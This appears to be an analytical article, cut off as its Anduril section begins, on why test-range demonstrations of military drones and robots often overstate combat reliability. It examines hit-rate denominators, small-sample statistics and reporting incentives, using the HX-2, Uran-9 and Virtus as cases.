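# Demonstrations and field reliability of autonomous military systems

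## What demonstrations, tests and combat records each measure

Autonomous military systems are aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that carry out at least part of a military task under the control of their own software. Manufacturers and armed forces try them on test ranges before soldiers have to rely on them. The results are often excellent, but results from combat are often much worse.

The HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, has an unusually wide gap between its test and combat results. It is a loitering munition, which flies over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. In a press statement, Helsing (2026) reported hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* relays the newspaper Welt's figure of 5 hits in 14 attempts in combat, which came from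 a Ukrainian document for the German defence ministry.

Both numbers may be accurate, but their usefulness depends on how much of the work the machine did alone, who set up the shots, and which attempts were counted.

### How much the machine does by itself

Remote control is at the low end of autonomy. A person steers the machine the whole way, usually by watching live video from its camera, as the pilot of an FPV (first-person-view) attack drone does. Route following is slightly more autonomous, because an operator only enters a series of points on a map and the machine travels between them. With terminal guidance, software steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has usually chosen, so the attack can continue even if the pilot loses contact. At the high end, the machine chooses and attacks the target itself.

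The Pentagon's main legal distinction falls just below that last step. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats the official definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance onto a target the pilot has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated the software is.

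A single label can also mislead because a weapon may be autonomous in one function and not in another. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided bomb moves and detonates without help, but a person chooses its target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but it cannot move and does not fire on its own.

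Most of the systems that soldiers and sellers call autonomous have low levels of autonomy. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the vast majority of uncrewed systems in the war in Ukraine as "far from autonomous" and says that every one of them still needs at least one human pilot. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers for the study. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Ukraine has no official definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. A headline about an autonomous assault may therefore describe one carried out with human-piloted drones.

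### What the machine depends on

A remotely steered drone needs a control link, the radio or cable connection that carries commands out and video back. Jamming (radio interference) can break a radio link, and so can hills and the curve of the earth. A drone descending toward its target may therefore lose contact just when the pilot most needs the video. Many Ukrainian and Russian crews now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* cites a briefing to the British Parliament that mentioned reports attributing 75% of Ukrainian drone losses to Russian electronic warfare. That figure is third-hand, so it is better treated as a rough indication of scale than as a measurement.

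Jammers also block satellite navigation. A drone can instead navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, but Steckler notes that this works best at high altitude, where satellite pictures give a good match, and badly in poor visibility. Rain, dust and smoke also hide targets from the camera, and both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable and plywood decoys.

Flying one HX-2 takes four soldiers, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026): a technician and an electrician to assemble and launch it, and a pilot and a navigator in a shelter nearby. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that testers should count such people as part of the system. In their example, software that is 95% reliable but whose errors the user struggles to correct may do worse in practice than software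 that is 90% reliable with a user who can step in. To illustrate with invented correction rates, a user who corrects 80% of the weaker program's errors raises the combined reliability to 98%, while a user who corrects none of the stronger program's errors leaves it at 95%, so a test of the software alone would rank the two in the wrong order.

### Four kinds of evidence

Events loosely called "tests" differ in who controls them. In a demonstration, a system's maker or sponsor chooses the conditions under which it is shown, usually to persuade. In a developmental test, engineers check whether the system meets its technical requirements. In an operational test, ordinary users operate it in conditions meant to resemble real use. A combat record is whatever count remains from fighting.

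| | Who chooses the conditions | Who operates | Who counts | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Maker or sponsor | Often the maker's staff or a hand-picked crew | Maker or sponsor | Maker or sponsor, by press release or video |
| Developmental test | Maker's engineers, then a government test team | Specialists | The same engineers and testers | Usually nobody outside the program |
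| Operational test | Military testers, ideally with independent approval | Ordinary soldiers | Testers independent of the maker | The test office, in part |
| Combat record | The enemy, the weather, and the crew that decides when to fly | Front-line crews, at times with the maker's staff beside them | The unit, often from another drone's video | Ministries, makers, journalists and leakers |

A successful demonstration shows that a machine can do a task at least once, which is worth knowing about a new technology, but it provides very little evidence of how often the machine will succeed.

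The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Simulation alone does not count. For major programs, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan in writing and decides how many of the weapons the testers get. Nobody who works for the maker may help conduct the test, except in jobs that company staff would also do in war, and the maker has no say in the criteria for collecting and judging the data. The weapon cannot go into full production until Congress has received the Director's report. The Secretary of Defense may attach comments to the report but may not edit it.

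Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in combat and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The office publishes a yearly summary of its work, most recently the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It has also issued procedures specific to AI in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

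Not all weapons go through this process. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, counts 265 programs on the Director's oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. The Director's office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 but only 30 in June, after the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts, and 45 by January 2026. The Pentagon also has a fast track for new weapons, the "middle tier" of acquisition. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), only 15 of the roughly 110 active programs on that track were on the oversight list in February 2026. Small drones, which are a large part of this subject, will often fall outside the strict rules altogether when an army buys them quickly and in batches.

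Many real events don't fit neatly into any row of the table. In November 2026, Germany's procurement office announced that two attack drones had passed live-fire trials, a step toward first deliveries and troop training (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). An announcement from a government buyer is better evidence than one from the manufacturer. But the troops who will use the drones had not yet been trained on them, so the trials look closer to a developmental test than an operational one.

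Combat records are also subject to selection, because crews can choose when to fly. The Ukrainian crew that DW visited had chosen its day based on wind, rain and cloud. When the sky clouded over anyway, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew abandoned the flight. Whoever keeps the tally decides whether to count that flight as a miss or leave it out.

### Hit rates and their denominators

A hit rate is hits divided by attempts. It means little until someone says what an attempt is.

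Suppose an army takes delivery of 100 drones. Fifty of them launch; the rest have dead batteries, faulty motors or a jammed catapult. Of the fifty, 25 reach the target area, and the others crash, lose their link or get shot down on the way. Twenty hit. (These numbers are invented.) The hit rate is then:

- 20 out of 100, or 20%, for drones delivered
- 20 out of 50, or 40%, for drones launched
- 20 out of 25, or 80%, for drones that reached the target area

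All three are correct descriptions of the same flights. A success rate of 100 percent would also be correct if the crews broke off the remaining five attacks because cloud hid the target and the unit counted only attacks that it carried through.

The chance that a delivered drone hits its target is the chance that it launches, times the chance that a launched drone arrives, times the chance that an arriving drone hits. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. A range trial with fresh drones, a short flight and no enemy pushes the first two factors close to one, so it mainly measures the third. The overall hit rate matters to an infantry commander who wants a truck destroyed, and to the treasury, which pays for an average of five drones per hit at 20% but would pay for 1.25 at 80%.

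Press reports rarely distinguish between these measures. Militarnyi gives the Ukrainian document's total as 14 "cases" and Defence24 as 14 "deployments", so it is unclear whether the total includes any drone that never left its catapult. Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) refers to "engagements" in an American exercise in Lithuania, while Grosswald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* refers to "sorties" in the same exercise. The two counts can differ because a drone can fly a sortie without engaging a target.

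The numerator of a hit rate needs to be defined as carefully as the denominator, because a hit may mean contact with the target, its destruction, or something vaguer. Defence24 reports that the HX-2 achieved its "intended effect". CSIS found that Ukrainian forces flying drones with autonomous navigation expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", which is a looser standard than would be used to score hits on a test range.

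### What a handful of shots can establish

Most of these counts are small, so even a hit rate calculated with the right denominator could partly reflect luck. Analysts usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range of true hit rates reasonably compatible with the result.

If a drone's true hit rate is $p$ and its shots are independent, its chance of hitting ten times out of ten is $p^{10}$. That chance is about 35% for a drone that hits 90% of the time, and about 2.5% for one that hits 69% of the time. The standard 95% confidence interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so for ten hits out of ten it runs from 69% to 100%. A perfect score in a trial this short therefore cannot rule out a true miss rate of more than one shot in four.

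A hundred hits out of a hundred would raise the lower end of the interval to 96%. Five hits in ten gives a wider interval, from about 19% to 81%. The "95%" describes the method. If it were used on a great many trials, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true hit rate.

The interval accounts only for chance. If the ten shots all took place on one clear afternoon, with one expert crew and one parked truck, then the 69% is a lower bound only for those conditions. More shots of the same kind would narrow the interval without making it more representative of conditions at the front. Shots with real users are also hard to get. Helmer and colleagues note that testers of AI software usually rely on enormous numbers of runs, whereas a trial with human operators gets tens of participants at best.

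### Why good and bad reports are both suspect

Almost everyone who publishes figures in this field stands to gain from them. When the Ukrainian document became public in early 2026, the German government was preparing contracts worth up to €300 million each for Helsing and its rival Stark Defence, so Helsing had an obvious reason to quote its best trials.

Soldiers also have reasons not to discuss faults publicly. Members of the Ukrainian crew told DW that they had found several shortcomings in the HX-2 but did not want to make them public. They were waiting for the maker's representatives to come and investigate, and they share a support chat with the company. Such a crew gains little by complaining to the press, where the enemy would also read the complaint. The incentives are stronger on camera. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* repeats a figure of about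 80% of launched drones, which came from soldiers talking to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-owned outlet.

Secrecy makes it easy to release only favorable results. UNITED24 Media reported that the German army, citing security, declined to comment on leaked results from a secret comparative trial before a senior officer publicly cited a hit rate above 90%. The security concern may well have been sincere, since a detailed account of failures would help jammer builders. Even so, outsiders get the flattering percentage and cannot examine the shots behind it.

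Militaries can overstate how well a system works even when they aren't selling it or using it in a war. Steckler served in a US Army unit that paired Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. The pairing worked poorly, and some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success, and a lack of ways for junior leaders to object. The Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing the program's end.

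Reports of failure can also mislead. Leakers choose what to release, for motives that readers can only guess at, and rival manufacturers and enemy governments have reason to spread stories of failure. Crashes also get more press coverage than routine flights. Bad results can go out of date, too. German officials and company representatives said the 5-in-14 figure reflected an earlier configuration of the drone. That is quite plausible, since the maker keeps changing the drone in response to complaints from the front, but a company would say this whether or not it was true. Outsiders would need a dated count of results for each version to check.

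## The Uran-9 robot tank in Syria

The Uran-9 is a Russian uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), a ground robot that people drive remotely or that drives itself, and it looks like a small tank. Russia tested it in the Syrian civil war. The most damaging account of its performance came from a researcher at the Russian Defence Ministry, who spoke under his own name and had no rival product to sell. His account is therefore better evidence than most reports of failure in this field, although it lacks some of the numbers a reader would need.

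### The claims from 2016

The Uran-9 debuted in September 2016. *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (Army Recognition, 2018) pictures it on display at that month's Army-2016 arms forum. It weighs 12 tons and is five metres long. Sébastien Roblin's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* (The National Interest, first appeared January 2019) lists its armament as a 30 mm automatic cannon, a machine gun, up to four guided anti-tank missiles with a range of about 6 km, and six to twelve rockets with thermobaric (fuel-air) warheads. A heavy truck carries two of the vehicles to the battlefield. An operator and a commander then control them by radio from an armoured lorry, using the turret's cameras to see.

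The Uran-9 is mostly remote-controlled. If the signal drops, its software can steer it around obstacles on a pre-programmed path. Roblin notes that some sources credit it with finding and engaging enemies without human direction, but nothing in the findings from Syria supports that.

The advertised control range was about 3 km. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) reports that a team of the vehicles could supposedly extend this to 6 km. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military robotics at the American research organisation CNA, calls the range "absolutely crucial", because the machine is meant to keep its operators away from the fighting.

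The Uran-9 received heavy publicity, including promotional videos, some set to music, and a place in Moscow's 2018 Victory Day parade. The state corporation Rostec offered the vehicle for export, and the commander of Myanmar's armed forces was photographed inspecting one. The Russian army had reportedly bought 22 in 2016. SOFREP's *Russia was happy to report that their tank drone fought in Syria* argues that Russia depends on foreign sales to help pay for its weapons programs, which gives it a reason to advertise combat experience whether or not it went well.

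Bendett points out that in one of the videos, the Uran-9 fires its machine gun while moving but its cannon only after stopping, and that the test range is a large open field with a few obstacles.

### What Anisimov reported from Syria

In May 2018 Russia announced that the Uran-9 had seen combat in Syria. A. P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at the Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, had described the results a month earlier at a conference held from 3 to 6 April at the naval academy in St Petersburg. He concluded that the vehicle could not perform the tasks the army had set for it. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reported his findings in English in June.

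The control link was the worst problem. Among low-rise buildings, operators could keep steady control at an average distance of only 300 to 500 metres, between a tenth and a sixth of the advertised range. Radio signals that carry live video travel more or less in straight lines, and a ground vehicle's antenna sits only a few metres up, so a row of houses can block the signal, which rarely happens with aircraft. At 300 metres, the lorry carrying the operators is also likely to come under fire.

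StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) offers another explanation, that the link to the vehicle had too little bandwidth to carry the data for the cameras, driving and weapons at the same time. It says commands took several seconds to arrive, and sometimes as long as a minute, but names no source for these claims. They are technically plausible, and the makers were reportedly trying to increase the vehicle's bandwidth by late 2018, but StrategyPage may simply have inferred the problem from that report.

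Operators also lost control altogether 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half. Roblin attributes these losses to buildings, hills and other terrain, and mentions jamming only as a further danger in a war zone like Syria. Even a one-minute loss could be fatal if it happens in front of an anti-tank gun. Small drones that lose their link can automatically circle or fly home, but a 12-ton vehicle stuck in a street cannot, and someone may have to retrieve it.

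The cameras and thermal sights let operators identify targets at no more than 2 km, compared with official figures of about 6 km by day and 3 km at night. A missile range of 6 km is of little use on its own if the crew can't identify targets beyond 2 km. StrategyPage attributes the shortfall to the thin data link, which would mean the sensors had a longer range than the operators could use, but Defence Blog's account of Anisimov's findings gives no cause. A separate optical device meant to detect enemy sights and observation instruments failed to do so and often produced false signals.

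The Uran-9 could fire effectively only when it was standing still. Modern tanks have stabilisers that hold the gun and sight on a target while the vehicle moves, but the Uran-9 had none for its weapons, sights or sensors. Its operators had to halt, find the target again and then shoot, which gave an enemy time to aim at a stationary vehicle. Firing the cannon while driving across any field would have revealed the fault, and StrategyPage says that testing should have caught it.

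Defence Blog reports that the cannon had six delays and one complete failure. Roblin interprets the delays as slow responses to fire commands and the failure as a command that never got through, which would mean the fault was in the control link. But Defence Blog lists both as unstable operation of the gun itself. The Russian word for a stoppage in a gun, *zaderzhka*, is also the everyday word for a delay, so the six "delays" may well have been jams that a translator rendered literally. A soldier in a crewed vehicle can often clear a jam within minutes, but someone would have had to walk out to the Uran-9 to do so.

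Finally, the Uran-9's rollers and suspension springs kept failing, and its chassis needed repairs in the field. StrategyPage links this to the poor video. The driver and commander of a crewed tank watch the ground ahead and steer around stumps and rubble, whereas a remote driver with a blurred and intermittent picture runs into them. If that is right, the bad video link caused some of the spring failures, and stronger springs would not have fixed the underlying problem.

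### One account and its many versions

Press accounts of the Syrian trial disagree on some basic facts. Two of the errors probably come from Business Insider India's *Russia's Uran-9 robot tank reportedly performed horribly in Syria* (2018).

| Account | Control range among buildings | Date given for Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Blog, June 2018 | 300–500 m, low-rise | None |
| Business Insider India, July 2018 | 984–1,640 feet, high-rise | Deployed "in May" |
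| Army Recognition, 2018 | 33–54 m, high-rise | Deployed in May 2017 |
| StrategyPage, January 2019 | 400 m | Sent in 2016 |
| The National Interest, January 2019 | 300–400 m, lightly urban | Test revealed in May 2018 |

The figure of 300 to 500 metres is almost certainly correct. It appears in the earliest report, and Bendett gives the same numbers. Business Insider India correctly converted them to 984 and 1,640 feet, but changed low-rise buildings to high-rise ones. Army Recognition's text follows Business Insider India's nearly word for word, including the high-rise buildings, but gives 33 to 54 metres. Someone who converted the feet to yards (328 and 547), misplaced the decimal point and labelled the result as metres would get 32.8 and 54.7. The error may have happened another way, but a tenfold conversion error is much more plausible than a second, independent measurement that nobody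 else reported.

The deployment date is harder to settle. It cannot be May 2018, since Anisimov was discussing the results in early April. Business Insider India seems to have mistaken the month of the announcement for the month of arrival. It says the vehicle was unveiled in September 2016 and deployed "in May", which a reader could easily take to mean the following May. Army Recognition's "May 2017" looks like that same sentence with a year added. The National Interest's *Russia's Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is in Trouble* (2018) dates the official confirmation to March instead.

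StrategyPage's date of 2016 for the trial is possible but unsupported. *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (Bendett, 2024) refers to the vehicle's use in Syria in 2018, which would place the trial in the first three months of that year. The safest conclusion is that the trial took place before April 2018, and probably after the vehicle's debut in September 2016.

Another document appears to be a second evaluation. In June 2019, Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* described it as an internal report on the Uran-9 by BAE Systems, the British arms company. A Twitter user called Abraxas Spa had posted copies. Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia's modern unmanned ground vehicle* covers the same material but says BAE released it, citing only the same Twitter account.

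Even if the document did come from BAE, it probably contains no new evidence. Its criticisms closely match Roblin's article, which was already in print. Both call the sensors "useless" when the vehicle is moving because they lack stabilisation, both describe "significant delays" when operators gave fire commands, and both give the sensors' maximum range as 1.25 miles. Overt Defense credits an unidentified BAE analyst with the forecast that such robots were 10 to 15 years from being ready, but the forecast is Anisimov's. Most likely, someone at BAE, or someone pretending to work there, compiled a briefing from press articles.

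*From Hype to Humiliation*, Kohanets's 2025 article for UNITED24 Media, sets out Anisimov's findings and then presents the BAE analysis as an external assessment that was "similarly critical". A reader would reasonably count two evaluations, one Russian and one British, when there is probably only one.

### How much weight the findings can bear

What remains is one talk by one researcher, relayed by the press. Bendett adds the caution "if true" to his own discussion of it.

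The main reason to believe the talk is that it went against the interests of the speaker's own side. Anisimov worked for the ministry that was buying the vehicle, and the state was trying to sell it abroad, so his institute had little to gain by inventing a 90-minute loss of control. It might have had a motive to stress the faults, since he recommended research into better links, navigation and sensors, some of which the institute may have hoped to do. But that motive doesn't easily explain such specific counts.

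The reports from the industry side are weaker evidence. In September 2018 a source told the defence publication Jane's that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment". Task & Purpose, an American military news site, quoted this in January 2019 and dismissed it as plainly false. Jane's also reported at the same time that the manufacturer, Kalashnikov Concern, was trying to improve the vehicle's range, response time and data bandwidth, as one would expect if Anisimov was right about the link.

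His numbers can't be turned into failure rates, because nobody has published how many missions the Uran-9 carried out, how many hours it ran, or how many rounds its cannon fired. If the robot had driven for a hypothetical 10 hours, 19 losses of control would mean one about every half hour, which no army could work with. If it had driven for 500 hours, they would mean one about every 26 hours, which might be tolerable if the two long losses had a cause that engineers could fix. Similarly, the seven problems with the cannon would be dreadful in 50 rounds but unremarkable in 50,000.

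The sample was also small. StrategyPage says that Russia sent two vehicles, the number in a standard set. Weak springs on two early vehicles may reflect a bad batch of parts. The evidence all comes from one war, in which Russia had an overwhelming military advantage over its opponents, as Bendett notes in 2024.

Some of the findings do not depend on how many missions the Uran-9 attempted. The missing stabilisers are a fact about the design. The finding about control range is nearly as solid, because if the link regularly gave out at 300 to 500 metres among low buildings, the operators could not have stood 3 km away in that kind of town. The evidence is therefore good enough to show that this version of the Uran-9 could not do its job in a built-up area, but not to give a failure rate or compare the vehicle with any other.

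It is sensible for an army to test a new machine in a war where little depends on it and record what breaks, so the trial was arguably not a scandal. The Russian military said that it had tested nearly 200 types of weapons in Syria, and Bendett considers it logical to have included the Uran-9. It is odd, though, that the army had reportedly bought its 22 vehicles in 2016, before the trial, and that the advertising had begun at about the same time.

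### Adoption, exercises and absence from Ukraine

The army adopted the Uran-9 anyway. Kalashnikov's general director, Vladimir Dmitriev, announced the decision to Russian state media in January 2019, nine months after Anisimov's talk. The upgrades may have worked by then, but outsiders can't tell because no one has published results from a repeat of the Syrian trial with the improved vehicle.

The public saw the Uran-9 in exercises. At Vostok 2018, the vehicles reportedly provided covering fire while engineers and mine-clearing robots removed simulated obstacles. At Zapad-2021, according to the official account that Bendett quotes in 2024, they "destroyed enemy units at a distance of 3-5 km". Those distances are well beyond the 2 km limit of the optics found in Syria, but Bendett describes Zapad as a scripted drill. If the crew already knew where the targets were, hitting one at 4 km shows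 that the missile works but reveals little about whether the optics had been fixed and the operators could have found the target themselves.

The Russian army apparently hasn't used the Uran-9 in Ukraine, though the full-scale invasion in 2022 gave it a much bigger opportunity to do so. Bendett found no sign of the vehicle in the fighting as of May 2024. Kohanets reported no verified combat use by October 2025 and no public export contract with Myanmar or anyone else. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) says the vehicle has "disappeared from view".

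The last two of these reports come from Ukrainian outlets, which have reason to favor this account, but Bendett has no such stake and his finding agrees with theirs. Ukrainska Pravda also argues that when ground robots are destroyed in this war, video of it inevitably appears. A few Uran-9s might have operated unnoticed in the rear, but regular use at the front would have been hard to hide.

Their absence doesn't show that they failed again, though, because armies also hold back equipment that is scarce, expensive or embarrassing to lose. Bendett says Russia mostly did not deploy its pre-war robots because the army had built very few of them, had not had time to work out tactics for using them alongside ordinary units, and had tested most of them where nothing threatened to destroy them. Some Russian analysts had warned in 2021 that artillery would annihilate vehicles like the Uran-9 in any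 large battle between armoured forces. Cheap attack drones have since made the front more dangerous for anything large and slow, a problem that even a perfect radio link would not have solved.

### The diagnosis of combat ground robots in general

In Bendett's summary, Anisimov treated the Uran-9's problems as common to ground robots worldwide. He named four weaknesses: little autonomy, little automation in how people manage and maintain the robots, short communication range, and trouble telling friend from foe. He added that an operator at a safe distance, following many camera and sensor feeds, may struggle to understand what is happening around the vehicle quickly enough to respond.

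These weaknesses reinforce one another. A robot with little autonomy needs constant instructions, so it needs a constant link to its operators. If that link has a short range, the operators must move closer to the robot and into danger. If the software could drive the vehicle to the next corner by itself, a one-minute loss of signal would hardly matter.

Anisimov expected that such robots would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he recommended using them in limited ways, such as helping to storm fixed, well-defended positions, preferably in one-time missions and while stationary, with repair crews close by. He said they should always work with other troops, because a breakdown could otherwise ruin the mission.

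His forecast points to a date between 2028 and 2033. In March 2026 the Russian think tank CSR North-West published a presentation, *Роботизация поля боя* (2026) ("Robotisation of the battlefield"), that still lists control links vulnerable to jamming, unreliable sensors and unreliable autonomous behaviour among the unsolved problems. It expects heavy combat robots, among which it includes the Uran, to be widely used in specialised units in 5 to 10 years, between 2031 and 2036, though it allows that some might see combat sooner. The expected wait has shortened by about five years in the eight years between the two forecasts.

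Smaller and cheaper ground robots reached the front much earlier, mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Heavy robots still have trouble maintaining their control link, even on home territory. In October 2026 the Shturm, a robot tank on a T-72 chassis, repeatedly lost contact with its control vehicle at its first exercise, according to Russian sources relayed by Stavrou (2026) in *Shturm*. However, Gordeev (2026) reported in *Yevkurov* that a deputy defence minister said afterwards that crewless tanks had confirmed their high effectiveness.

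## Failed trials of Stark and Anduril systems, and the makers' replies

The Uran-9 failed in a war, and a researcher on the buyer's side made the failure public. Two Western start-ups, Stark of Berlin and Anduril of the United States, had most of their known failures in trials and exercises. Newspapers reported these in late 2025, largely from leaks. Both companies replied that a weapons maker has to crash things to learn. This reply has considerable merit, but it fits some of the failures much better than others.

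### Four attacks and no hits

Stark, founded in 2024, makes the Virtus, a loitering munition that takes off and lands vertically. Two armies tested it a few days apart in October 2025. The Financial Times first reported the trials, and The Jerusalem Post summarises that report at length.

The first trial took place near Munster in northern Germany, for the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr). Stark's Virtus drone missed in both of its attacks. One drone veered off course and came down in woodland after missing its target by more than 150 metres, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results*. At Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, the Virtus again missed in both attempts. Helsing's HX-2 reportedly hit its targets at both events.

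Accounts differ on how many battery fires there were and when they started. The Jerusalem Post describes a fire in each country, while DroneXL mentions only one, on impact. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the Kenyan exercise, reports that a battery burst into flames in mid-air. A fire in flight could cause a miss, whereas one on impact is probably just a result of the crash.

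Temperatures of 35 degrees and torrential rain made flying difficult in Kenya, but the weather can't fully explain the misses there, since the Virtus had also missed in Germany. Mistakes by soldiers can't explain them either. The British Army wanted its own troops to handle the equipment, but two people told the Financial Times that Stark refused to let soldiers fly the Virtus and would risk only two of the four drones it had brought.

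Stark's chief executive, Uwe Horstmann, told the German broadcaster NTV that feedback placed the Virtus "among the absolute top performers". After the leak, the company said, "We did not crash once or twice, we have crashed a hundred times." It said this was how it tests and develops drones for the front in Ukraine. Stark did not say how many flights it had made, so the crash rate cannot be calculated from this statement.

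A spokesperson also told Militarnyi, in *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, that the exercises were experimental and that the company had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya. This is compatible with the two misses, because a Virtus that doesn't attack anything can land and fly again, so four drones could easily complete a dozen missions. Such flights show that the aircraft flies properly, but not that it hits its targets.

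The drone missed all four times in the October trials, which is compatible with a drone that hits about half the time but not with an excellent one under the same conditions. If the true hit rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of four misses is $(1-p)^4$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 53%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the hit rate is 53%. A drone with a 90% hit rate would miss all four times in only one of 10,000 sets of four attempts.

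Even the 53% bound may be too low. If both drones at each site missed because of one shared fault, such as a wrong setting, the trials gave only two independent results, and the bound rises to 78%.

### The contract and the later trials

Germany had provisionally selected Stark for a contract worth about €300 million, subject to further trials and parliamentary approval. It had also selected Helsing and the long-established arms company Rheinmetall, which reportedly had not taken part in the October trials. This gives some support to the start-ups' complaint about the coverage, since a company that skips a trial has no misses to leak. But Rheinmetall could not produce a working demonstrator for the next round of tests and dropped out of the first contracts, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DroneXL (2026).

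That round took place in December 2025 at the army's combat training centre in the Altmark. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, afterwards put the probability of destroying a target above 90% for both the HX-2 and the Virtus. Official video showed an attack on a truck-sized target. The Bundeswehr said every participating manufacturer had scored direct hits.

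Breuer's figure came without the total number of shots, and it's unclear whether each drone reached 90% separately. If the HX-2 had hit with 20 of 20 shots and the Virtus with two of four (invented numbers), their combined hit rate would have been 92%.

If the Virtus did reach 90% by itself, something must have changed since October, because four straight misses would be very unlikely at that rate. Stark may have found and fixed a fault, which is feasible in under two months if the problem was in the software or the batteries. The December shots may also have been easier, or the count may have left out some attempts. Stark's supporters assume the first explanation and its critics tend to assume one of the others, but the published evidence can't settle the question.

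On 25 February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved about €270 million for 2,200 of Stark's Virtus drones and a similar sum for 4,300 of Helsing's HX-2s, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. Contract options would have allowed purchases of up to €2.86 billion from Stark and €1.46 billion from Helsing, according to documents seen by the Financial Times and reported by DroneXL (2026). The committee capped both companies at €1 billion and required a new vote before further spending.

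STARK (2026) announced that joint testing had demonstrated the Virtus drone's "performance, accuracy and reliability", and that full delivery depends on the drone passing qualification, the formal process in which the buyer checks that a weapon is safe and works. The government bought a conditional option on a drone that had done badly in October and apparently well in December, so the popular account that Germany rewarded a drone that couldn't hit anything is unfair.

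The Bundeswehr's expectations for combat seem much lower than the December result. According to a photo caption in *Loitering Munition* (2026), from the German defence news site hartpunkt, the Bundeswehr apparently expects an effective hit rate of at least 25% in combat for these systems. That is close to the 30% rate in the press speculation to which Breuer seemed to be responding. His statement doesn't contradict the 25% figure, because he was describing results on a training area. At a true hit rate of 25%, a drone would miss on all four attempts in almost a third of such trials.

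If the contract covered only drones, each Virtus would cost about €123,000. Each hit would then cost €136,000 at a 90% hit rate and €491,000 at 25%.

Trials continued through 2026. In April the Virtus took part in tests at the Ohrdruf training area, where the drones engaged stationary and moving targets, according to SPARTANAT (2026). STARK concluded that the systems "perform reliably in battlefield condition[s]", but the tests only partly reproduced those conditions because there was no enemy. Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with STARK loitering munitions* repeats STARK's conclusion without giving a hit count.

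The live-fire trials that Germany's procurement office announced in November are better evidence. The Virtus completed them in late August and the HX-2 in November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). A Bundeswehr release in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) says the drones had to hit assigned targets reliably and their warheads had to detonate properly. Much of the testing took place at a government range in Meppen with its own measuring equipment. The release doesn't give the number of shots or the pass mark, and it says the overall qualification is still under way.

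hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reported on 4 December that a regiment in Varde had become the first Danish unit to complete operator training on the Virtus drone. This makes an operational test with ordinary crews possible.

### Anduril's crashes and idled boats

Anduril is much larger than Stark. Palmer Luckey founded it in 2017, and investors valued it at $30.5 billion in 2025. It sells drones, sensors and a program called Lattice that coordinates and directs uncrewed machines. Reuters and the Wall Street Journal published investigations of Anduril's failures in the last week of November 2025.

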